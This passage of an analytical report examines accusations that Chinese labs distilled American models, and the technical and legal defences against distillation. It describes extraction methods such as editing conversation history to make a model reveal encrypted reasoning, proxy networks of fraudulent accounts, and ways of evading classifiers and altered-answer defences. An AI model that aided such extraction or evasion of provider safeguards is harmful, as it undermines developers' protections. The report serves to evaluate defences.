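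The advisory's dates are a more serious problem. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. According to Epoch AI, at least eight of the 12 American models came out after that, some of them much later.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release date |
|---|---|
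| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |

The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times that year, most recently in December. But even then the list contradicts the agencies' own dates, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't exist in mid-2025. DeepSeek may still have distilled American models, but the list is not evidence that the original R1, which caused alarm in Washington, depended on Claude or GPT-5.

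The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use. Using that model does not seem to count as extracting a restricted capability.

The agencies and Lambert disagree more directly about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. The agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Fedasiuk (2026) reports in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Fable. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3 because there wasn't enough time. Anthropic had also withdrawn Fable 5 from everyone between 12 June and 1 July. Anthropic reports one distillation case involving a Fable model, but that doesn't show whether the data reached K3 before its release. The agencies may have evidence they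 can't publish, but Lambert's doubts seem reasonable on the public record.

### How the accused responded

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba didn't immediately answer a request for comment in June.

After American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis. It called them a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm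 commitments.

The double-standard argument has some basis. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, trained its Inkling model partly on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Fudan University's example is weaker because it involves fine-tuning, not distillation: Cursor, an American coding company, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5's published weights. In both cases, Moonshot had released the weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to train on their models' answers.

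Some large American companies also objected to a crackdown. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) summarises it as a request that policymakers not confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. These companies have commercial interests too, since several sell chips or hosting to people who use open models.

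### How much of China's progress distillation explains

SCSP tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

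SCSP cautions that this convergence doesn't prove distillation caused it, because benchmark scores can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from what they gained by distillation. The timing fits poorly with distillation as the main cause. Most of the narrowing had happened by January 2025, yet the agencies date every company's campaigns except DeepSeek's to mid-2025 or later. The gap widened during the rest of 2025, while several campaigns were allegedly under way. However, it might have widened more without them, and Chinese researchers were already distilling American models on a small scale in 2024.

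Both sides cite the short delay between American and Chinese releases as evidence. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a steady lag of a few months would be expected if Chinese companies distilled each new American model and then released their own. The Ministry of Commerce cites the short delay in Chinese companies' favour. Neither argument is strong. A short delay could still leave time for distillation, because a company that can switch to a new teacher model within a day doesn't need long to collect data. The steady lag could also result from a steady difference in computing power, which is Epoch AI's tentative explanation.

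The American agencies cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns to support their claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy. CNAS adds that the companies are competent and face fierce competition, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" to put so much effort into something that didn't work. It also quotes Fudan researcher Wang Xiang as saying that Chinese companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and notes that China has few firms that sell expert-written training data.

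This is good evidence that distillation is worth its small cost to the companies, but not that they would fail without it. Beren argues that American laboratories distil too, but from people, by paying data companies billions of dollars for experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies copy from models because it is cheaper, and could hire Chinese experts if they had to. On this view, China's data industry is small because distillation is easy, and would grow if distillation became difficult.

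Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives their view some support. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, and a student model can occasionally outperform its teacher, but these results would still be surprising if the company had mainly copied.

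A proper test of how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that outside researchers have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models' strengths and weaknesses don't settle the question either. The models do relatively well at software engineering and worse at abstract puzzles, perhaps because technical skills are easier to distil, or perhaps because Chinese companies chose to work on skills they can sell.

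Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers a good deal of computing and some months of work, but the public evidence doesn't support calling it the core of their strategy. Fedasiuk expects that stopping it would slow Chinese progress without ending it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most, because large technology companies have valuable data of their own. Lambert thinks the benefit is shrinking as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

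### Students that become teachers

Even if an American provider blocked every distiller, the models that distillers have already trained would still exist. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of their models, so other developers can distil those models without an American account. CNAS worries that this spreads one Chinese company's gains to the rest.

Distilled capabilities can also spread back to the United States. Thinking Machines did not need to break anyone's terms to train Inkling on text from Kimi K2.5. If K2.5 had been trained on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's capabilities may have passed to an American competitor through two rounds of training.

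## Technical defences against distillation

American developers can limit what future student models learn, though they can't recall those that already exist. Companies and researchers have built defences for every stage of handling a request. A developer can check who opens an account, block suspicious requests, hide the model's reasoning, alter its answers, or mark its text to help recognise students later trained on it. Hiding the reasoning has the most evidence behind it, but even that seems to make distillation less effective without stopping it.

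### Account checks and traffic monitoring

A developer's first chance to stop a distiller is when someone opens an account. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest students, researchers and founders also have to prove more before they can start work. A distiller who buys access from a transfer station doesn't have to pass these checks, because the station's suppliers set up the accounts.

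Once an account is open, the developer can learn more from its overall traffic than from any single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such prompt looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations sent by hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at the same narrow skill suggest that someone is assembling a training set. Anthropic also looks for links between accounts. It says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns, whereas Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

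*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) states that an API can't distinguish a distillation query from a legitimate one. This is often true of a single query, but a distiller needs thousands, so monitoring can still detect a pattern across them. A proxy that mixes in other customers' requests makes that pattern harder to detect.

Banning accounts does little if the distiller can replace them. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those it banned. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that by October Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after they began. The speed of these bans may matter more than their number, because an account that lasts two hours can't collect much and its owner still has to pay for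 the next one.

Monitoring can also flag a company that isn't distilling. On 24 November 2026 an anonymous user on the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of collecting Claude's answers to train a model, and had given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user said the company trained no models, and suspected that automated tests it reran whenever it changed its AI settings had led to the accusation. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) stresses that none of this is confirmed. The user didn't publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic hadn't commented publicly two days later. The story is at least plausible, because automated tests, like distillation, send large numbers of nearly identical prompts, and a company would find it hard to prove within a day that it isn't training a model.

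### Request classifiers

Anthropic runs a two-stage classifier on most of its main commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The classifier is a program that sorts requests or answers into two categories, "attempt to extract hidden reasoning" and "everything else". 许 reports that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Anthropic says this is close to the rate for its safeguards against biological weapons.

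Even at this low rate, honest users may notice wrongful blocks. If the true rate were exactly 0.1% per request and errors were independent, a coding agent that sent 500 requests in a day would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). The share of blocks that are correct also depends on how rare extraction is. If one request in 10,000 is a real attempt and the classifier catches every one, it will block about ten honest requests for each real attempt.

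On 24 September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. It also tightens usage limits on accounts that repeatedly send such requests. The charge makes sense as a deterrent because, without it, someone can keep varying a request for free until one version works. However, honest customers also pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake.

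OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November, describes a layered defence of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, relays the main result: in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

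If these odds held for every attempt, a distiller who wanted 100,000 reasoning traces would have needed about 185,000 attempts against the older model and would need 50 million against the newer one. That many attempts would be expensive and very easy to notice. But the test can only include attacks that OpenAI's testers know about, and distillers will presumably look for others.

This kind of classifier also does not prevent distillation from ordinary answers. Asking a coding model to fix a bug is normal use, and the corrected code is useful for training a student model even without the original model's reasoning.

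### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Developers' APIs now return less information than they used to. Many once listed the probabilities of likely tokens. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, note that many providers have since restricted this feature because of the risk of extraction. Developers later restricted access to reasoning traces too. OpenAI has shown only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 4.

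Distillers want a model's full reasoning traces because they show how it breaks a problem into steps, including steps that never appear in its answer. The operators of the campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September had been trying to get these traces since at least the first week of July.

Anthropic measured how much summarising a model's reasoning limits distillation. It trained one student model on the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of them, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software projects. The student trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

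Whether that difference is large depends on the student model's score before any training. Xu's account of the experiment omits this score, which makes Anthropic's claim hard to judge. The table shows how much the conclusion would change with four hypothetical starting scores.

| Student's score before training | Gain from full traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
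| 20% | 60.4 points | 51.8 points | 86% |
| 40% | 40.4 points | 31.8 points | 79% |
| 60% | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 58% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 17% |

The experiment supports hiding the full trace, however well the student could program beforehand. If the student began as a weak programmer, summaries gave it most of what the full traces would have. Summaries would be a strong defence only if the student was already good, as a Chinese laboratory's own model would be, because they may then have taught it very little.

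O'Shei reports a similar result from OpenAI. Student models trained on exact traces of coding and defensive security work did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

An independent study that does include starting scores is less reassuring for developers. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the visible outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the reasoning summaries that the API returns. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified and from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, which tests whether an agent can complete everyday tasks in simulated apps.

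Another experiment used an open-weight teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, to separate the value of the summaries from that of the visible actions. The same small student rose from 7% to 18% on AppWorld when trained only on the teacher's actions, and to 35% when short summaries of the teacher's reasoning were added. A developer that stopped returning summaries would therefore probably remove a good part of the benefit to the student. However, a student that scores 28% on SWE-bench Verified is far from a leading model, and these results don't show how much a large, capable student would gain.

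*DistillGuard* found that a defence's effect also depends on the type of task. Jiang collected answers to 10,000 prompts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, applied one of nine defences to them, and trained a smaller Qwen2.5 model on the result. With no defence, the smaller model scored 67.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. When Jiang removed the working from the answers, the score fell to 31.4%. Removing the working did not harm the smaller model's coding, probably because a finished program contains most of the reasoning needed to write it.

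The mathematics result may make the protection look stronger than it is. A student model that trains on thousands of answers without working could learn to stop showing its own, and so get worse at problems it could previously solve. A distiller who noticed this could leave those examples out.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) found that some defences look effective immediately after distillation but fail once the student model is trained further.

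O'Shei objects that when developers hide reasoning, honest customers can't see tokens they pay for and need, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated agent has gone off course. Someone who can read it may stop the agent before it deletes something. O'Shei concedes that reasoning traces aren't completely reliable. A summary would preserve part of the warning that reasoning gives, but one good enough to reveal a mistake in the agent's plan probably also contains information a student model could learn from.

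### Preserved thinking

Hiding a model's reasoning takes more than leaving it out of the answer, because the model often needs it again. In a long conversation, the customer's software sends the history back to Claude with each new request. The history includes "thinking blocks", which contain Claude's earlier reasoning, encrypted so that the customer can't read it. Claude can still read it, so distillers were able to get Claude to reveal it by altering earlier parts of the conversation.

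According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed, in which case Claude answers without that reasoning. O'Shei writes that OpenAI has a similar measure, which automatically drops the reasoning that follows an edited message.

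The rule applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among them. This spared existing customers on those four models from having to change their software, but distillers can still use older accounts to avoid the rule. The rule also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so a distiller can't avoid it by buying from one of them.

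On four models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, only the account that created a thinking block, or one linked to it, can reuse the block. Distillers whose account is banned can therefore no longer continue its transcripts on a new one. The restriction also protects private information if somebody leaks or shares a transcript.

Many honest developers edit conversations, for example to save money by shortening a long history, to insert a reminder or to give the agent a new tool halfway through a task. These developers have to change their products, and Anthropic has released trial features for shortening conversations and switching tools to replace the most common edits. Removing the thinking blocks is a poor long-term solution, because Claude may generate many more tokens without them. Anthropic can reuse earlier computation more often when histories are unchanged, which makes developers'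 requests cheaper and faster. People who use Claude Code or Anthropic's own apps don't have to do anything.

### What Anthropic's 90 to 99% reduction means

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence of a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data distillers collected. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, quotes a narrower claim, that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

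The two ends of that range would have very different effects. Based on Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax, a 90% cut would have left the two companies with a combined 15 to 40 billion tokens, well above Epoch AI's figure of about four billion for distilling R1. A 99% cut would have left 1.5 to 4 billion. The comparison is rough because Lambert was estimating all tokens and Anthropic was counting reasoning, but it suggests that a laboratory could manage a 90% cut without much trouble, while a 99% cut would force it to be very selective.

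Anthropic can count only the extraction it knows about. If some distillers switched to a method it doesn't detect, the recorded total would fall even though they were collecting as much text as before. The total also measures only the amount of text collected, so a fall doesn't show how much worse the distillers' models became. A laboratory that loses access to the reasoning can still train on the visible answers, as Kopiczko and colleagues did.

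许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. At $25 per million, a trillion output tokens would bring in $25 million, though much of the traffic was probably cheaper input. Anthropic admits that doing nothing would have been easier, since illicit distillers are paying customers. It also warns that they can move to a less protected model, so one company's defences may mainly send the business to a competitor. This is a fair argument for common standards, though it also serves the interests of Anthropic, which has already paid for its own defences.

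### Altered answers

A developer can also leave the answer visible but make it less useful for training, though honest customers receive the altered answer too.

Jiang tested two simple ways of altering a model's answers to hinder distillation. The first had another model rephrase every answer. This gave no real protection: with the heaviest rephrasing, the student model scored 69.4% in mathematics, slightly more than the 67.8% it scored with no defence. The second replaced up to 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. This lowered the student's score for open-ended conversation from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 and hardly affected mathematics or coding. The protection is small, and no business could sell a service that deliberately gives wrong answers to nearly a third of its customers' questions.

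Of the 27 combinations of nine defences and three benchmarks, only removing the reasoning from mathematics answers substantially protected the teacher. But Jiang compared students trained on defended answers with students trained on undefended ones, and did not subtract what the student could do before training. The student was already a capable model, so its coding score may have held up because it already knew how to code, regardless of what the answers contained.

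Antidistillation sampling is more precise. At each position, it makes the teacher more likely to choose words that would harm a student. In a simplified form, the altered probability of a token v is

p′(v) ∝ p_T(v) · exp(λ d(v))

where p_T(v) is the teacher's usual probability, d(v) estimates how much training on that token would increase a student's errors, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The developer estimates d using a small student model of its own. Take the earlier example, where the teacher would write "so" with probability 60%, "therefore" with 30% and "hence" with 10%. If λd is 1 for "hence" and 0 for the others, the probabilities become about 51%, 26% and 23%. A reader would scarcely notice, but a student trained on a lot of such text would learn the wrong habits.

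In practice, readers notice when a model's outputs have been altered to hinder distillation. Libon and colleagues found that, on school-level mathematics problems, lowering the student's accuracy by about 40% also lowered the teacher's by 20%. Few customers would accept that loss of accuracy in the model they use.

*Trace rewriting* changes the reasoning after the model has written it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) aim to make the traces less useful for training and to plant a mark that the developer can check for later. Like most researchers studying altered outputs, they assume in their tests that the distiller asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back.

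### How strong an attacker the tests assume

Libon and colleagues argue that judging whether a defence against distillation works requires first specifying whom it is meant to stop. They describe an attacker with three properties.

The query budget, Q, is the number of requests the attacker can send. It is limited by money, the developer's usage limits and account bans. The data budget, D, is the number of different prompts the attacker has. Good prompts are often scarcer than requests, and an attacker with more requests than prompts can send the same prompt several times. Earlier research usually treated the two budgets as one number. The interface profile, P, describes what the API accepts and returns, and what the provider does to the text in between. For example, it includes whether the API returns token probabilities and whether the provider summarises reasoning.

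A re-evaluation of antidistillation sampling used the same models and the same 5,231 mathematics problems as the defence's inventors. The original evaluation had assumed one request per problem and a plain text interface. Even under those conditions, a student model did significantly better than in the published results after simple processing of the collected answers, which needs no further requests. The re-evaluation then varied the number of requests and one feature of the interface. It concludes that small, realistic changes of this kind are enough to reverse the finding on whether the defence works.

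This affects the other academic results unevenly. Jiang tested only the simplest attacker and reasons that a defence which fails against it will also fail against a stronger one. Most of *DistillGuard*'s negative findings therefore probably hold, but its one successful defence, removing the reasoning from mathematics answers, might fail against a stronger attacker. Libon and colleagues tested one defence on small models, so their experiments don't prove that every altered output is easy to repair. But they do give a regulator good reason to ask which attacker a company had in mind when it says its model is protected.

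A provider controls some elements of the framework. Usage limits and bans reduce Q. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic has narrowed P by removing an option that let customers write the beginning of Claude's answer. A provider has much less influence over D, because a distiller can write or buy prompts elsewhere.

### Hidden changes and the dispute over Fable 5

Altered answers work best if the distiller doesn't know about them. A distiller who notices a block will know to try something else, but one who receives subtly worse answers may add them to the training set and end up with a worse model.

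As a safeguard, Anthropic made some of Claude Fable 5's answers worse without telling users. It ended this undisclosed degradation in June 2026 after researchers objected. Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless recommended subtly changing responses as a defence against distillation.

The agencies' advice is easier to defend when a developer is confident that a customer is a distiller. But the developer will sometimes be wrong, and an honest customer cannot discover a hidden error. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a visible block is an occasional nuisance that the customer can report, but a hidden change could put a bug into a program or spoil a scientific result, and the customer might blame their own work. Researchers who measure a model's safety or capabilities have a particular reason to object, since they would be measuring the safeguard without knowing it. If a suspected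 account belongs to a proxy, it may also carry innocent customers' requests.

A subtler form of alteration already seems to be in use. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of Claude Code's source showing that Anthropic's API silently adds made-up tool descriptions to the instructions in some sessions. Anyone who trains on records of those sessions also trains on the false descriptions. This probably harms honest users less than a wrong answer would, provided that Claude never tries to use the made-up tools.

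A developer could announce that it alters answers to suspected distillers without saying which answers it has altered. Customers would then know about the risk when they chose the service, but they couldn't tell whether a particular answer had been altered.

### Watermarks

A watermark doesn't prevent distillation. It leaves a statistical pattern in the teacher's text that may help the developer identify a student afterwards.

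In one common watermarking design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each position, and the model slightly favours tokens from one half. In 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 5,000 should be favoured ones, with a standard deviation of 50. If a student model produced 5,200, the count would be four standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

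This works only if the student picks up the preference during training. If the student's maker rewrote the text or mixed it with a lot of other data, the student may learn only a faint version, and the developer would then need far more of the student's output to detect the preference. Jiang recommends watermarking as more robust than altering answers and considers it harmless to text quality, but left it out of the *DistillGuard* experiments.

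The developer also has to be able to query the student model. This is easy with Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models, whose weights are public, but impossible if a company uses its student model only internally.

A positive watermark test would be better evidence than a Chinese model's tendency to call itself Claude, because a model can pick up a famous name from ordinary web pages. It still wouldn't establish who collected the text or whether they broke an agreement. If Kimi K2.5 had learned a watermark from Claude and passed a trace of it to Thinking Machines' Inkling, a test might implicate an American company that had never queried Claude for training data.

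### The reported delay of GLM-5.5

Laboratory tests can't establish whether these defences slow a real competitor. The best public evidence is a November 2026 Reuters report that safeguards against distillation helped delay Z.AI's model GLM-5.5. The defences could be expected to affect Z.AI, because Anthropic accuses it of having distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models.

The report relies on unnamed sources, who may be well placed to know but whose evidence nobody else can examine. The delay also coincided with new chip rules, so a shortage of computing power, rather than of training data, may have caused it, as could many other problems.

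It would help to know what Z.AI was waiting for. If it had the chips but was paying people to write examples that it used to take from Claude, the safeguards would account for much of the delay. The progress of other Chinese laboratories would also be evidence, since if the safeguards work, those that relied most on American models should have been delayed longest. For now, the report makes it more likely that the defences delayed at least one distiller, but it is not a good basis for estimating by how long.

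## Licences, terms of service and penalties for distillation

A developer whose technical defences fail can turn to the law. Since 2022, companies and researchers have included clauses on distillation in their licences and terms of service, but no court appears to have decided whether those clauses can be enforced against a distiller. Congress is considering bills that would add government penalties.

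### Licences that cover hosting and distillation

BigScience, an international group of researchers, released the open-weight language model BLOOM in 2022 and published the OpenRAIL-M licence the same year. The licence lets anyone use a model for any purpose not on a list of harmful ones, and anyone who distributes the model must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The drafters evidently knew about the hosted-software gap, because their definition of distribution includes offering the model "as a hosted service", for example through an API. The definition covers hosts who haven't modified the model, whereas section 13 of the AGPL exempts hosts who haven't modified the software.

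The licence also covers distilled models. Its definition of a derivative includes any model made by transferring patterns from the original's weights or output "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly", and expressly mentions training on synthetic data. If a company trains a student model on the original's answers and puts it online, the same prohibitions on use should apply to the student's users.

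Google borrowed most of this in 2024 for the terms of Gemma, its family of open-weight models. The terms treated hosting as distribution and defined distilled models in nearly the same words. Google added that Gemma's outputs were not derivatives and claimed no rights in them. A user could publish, without conditions, a story written by Gemma, but the terms still applied to a model trained on such stories to write like Gemma.

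The test of similar performance leaves some cases unclear, because neither licence specifies how similar a student model must be. For example, if a company has Gemma label 10,000 emails as spam or genuine and trains a small filter on the labels, the filter performs like Gemma at that one task but can't do anything else.

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such conditions. The old terms still apply to earlier Gemma models, and OpenRAIL-M still applies to models released under it.

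### User and revenue thresholds

Meta's Llama licences require a company to get separate permission to use a version of Llama if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released that version. A company that passes 700 million later can keep using the version it has.

The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 banned using the models' outputs to improve any other large language model. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta replaced the ban with a requirement that anyone who trains a model on Llama or its outputs and makes it available must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Llama 4, from 2025, has the same rule. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is built on Llama 3.3, but its name doesn't start with "Llama" as the rule requires. Meta doesn't appear to have sued over it.

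Meta's usage policies for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 give people and companies based in the European Union no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. They may still use a product that somebody else has built on those models.

Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence with one extra condition. Any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

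| Licence | Does hosting count? | Does a student trained on outputs count? | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M | Yes | Yes, if its maker wants it to perform similarly | Pass on the use restrictions | In force for models released under it |
| Gemma terms | Yes | Yes, on the same test | Pass on the use restrictions | In force for older models, but not Gemma 4 |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Yes, if the product or service contains the model | Yes, for the naming rule | Credit Llama; get permission above 700 million users | In force |
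| Kimi K2.5 | Yes, above the threshold | Not mentioned | Display the model's name | In force |

### Composer 2 and the Kimi licence

Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Within about a day, a developer noticed that the model's name in Cursor's software referred to Kimi. Cursor then acknowledged using Kimi K2.5 and said that this base accounted for about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model.

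Press reports put Cursor's revenue above $2 billion a year, or roughly $167 million a month, eight times Moonshot's threshold. Moonshot's condition applies to use in a product, so as written it required Cursor to display the name. A licence whose conditions applied only to distributing copies would have required nothing of Cursor, which only hosted the model.

A Moonshot employee publicly questioned whether Cursor had complied. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. The terms of that partnership aren't public, but they may have replaced the display rule, in which case there was no breach. A Cursor founder conceded that the company should have credited Kimi from the start.

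Hosting did not get around the wording of Moonshot's licence, which is encouraging, but the episode is less encouraging about enforcement. Moonshot could have learned about an unannounced use from its partner, but the public learned of this one only because Cursor left a name visible.

### Output clauses in API terms

The main API providers also restrict what customers may do with a model's outputs. Google bars developers from using its Gemini API to build competing models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have similar clauses, described earlier. Those two companies also assign any rights they hold in the outputs to the customer, so a customer can own an output and still be bound by a promise not to train a competing model on it.

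*Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) suggests that companies want this control because the lasting advantage in AI comes less from any one output than from what a system learns over time. Companies use contracts to decide who benefits from that learning.

Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford wrote the leading study of whether these contracts work, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). They observed that people regularly broke the terms, and that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sued for damages or a court order to stop. Developers have since accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, but none appears to have sued one over it. A developer can suspend an account without going to court, whereas a lawsuit could end with a ruling that the clause is unenforceable.

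### Contract claims and people who never agreed

A contract claim is strongest against a company that opened an account in its own name and clicked to accept the terms. American courts generally enforce such agreements. The developer would still have to prove a loss, which is hard if the customer paid full price for every token. The developer could claim for sales lost to the student model, but it would have to show how many of that model's users would otherwise have paid for the original.

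A claim for breach of the terms of service is weaker against people who get a model's answers from someone else. Vicuna's developers trained it on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. OpenAI's terms bound those users, but someone who finds an answer on a public website hasn't agreed to those terms by doing so.

If a laboratory buys conversation logs from a transfer station, knowing that the reseller is breaking its contract with the developer and paying it to do so, the developer could sue the laboratory for inducing the breach, which is a separate wrong in American law. The developer would have to prove what the laboratory knew. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying third parties' conversations as harder to stop than direct attacks.

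Even a customer who clearly accepted the terms has a possible defence, because contracts are governed by state law and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius, whose terms forbade visitors to copy lyrics for commercial use. Genius didn't own the songs, and the court thought it was trying to enforce something like a copyright in them. In 2024 a California judge ruled against X, formerly Twitter, which had tried to use its terms to stop the company Bright Data from collecting public posts.

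Other courts follow a 1996 decision that a contract isn't equivalent to copyright, because it binds only the people who accept it. Henderson and Lemley think that the recent trend may undermine developers' claims, and that clauses against competition will probably be harder to enforce than clauses against harmful use.

### Copyright in answers and weights

Copyright binds even people who never agreed to a developer's terms, but in the United States it protects only human authorship. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a machine can't be an author, and the US Copyright Office doesn't consider a prompt alone enough to make the user the author. If an answer does contain some human work that copyright protects, that work is more likely to be the customer's than the developer's. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture, but gave it to the person who wrote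 the prompts.

It is also doubtful that copyright protects weights. People choose the training data and design the training process, but an automated calculation sets the weights. Henderson and Lemley conclude that weights and outputs are largely outside copyright, which makes it unclear whether developers have anything to license.

Whether model weights can be copyrighted hardly matters in a case about distillation through an API, because the distiller never copies the weights, but it could matter a great deal for open-weight licences. The GPL works because copying a program without permission infringes its author's copyright, so a company that wants to distribute copies needs the licence. If nobody owns a copyright in BLOOM's weights, a company that downloads them from another site without accepting OpenRAIL-M may not need BigScience's permission. OpenRAIL-M's terms cover hosted use, which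 the GPL's do not, but the right behind them is much weaker than the one behind the GPL.

One lawsuit over AI training somewhat resembles a distillation case. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a legal search tool, but Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, refused to license its content. Ross trained its tool on material based on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that Ross had infringed copyright and that its copying wasn't fair use, partly because Ross was building a competitor. Ross appealed. Human editors wrote the headnotes, which gave Thomson Reuters an advantage that Anthropic and OpenAI lack.

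### Trade secrets and hidden reasoning

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A model's ordinary answers fit this definition poorly because any account holder can see them.

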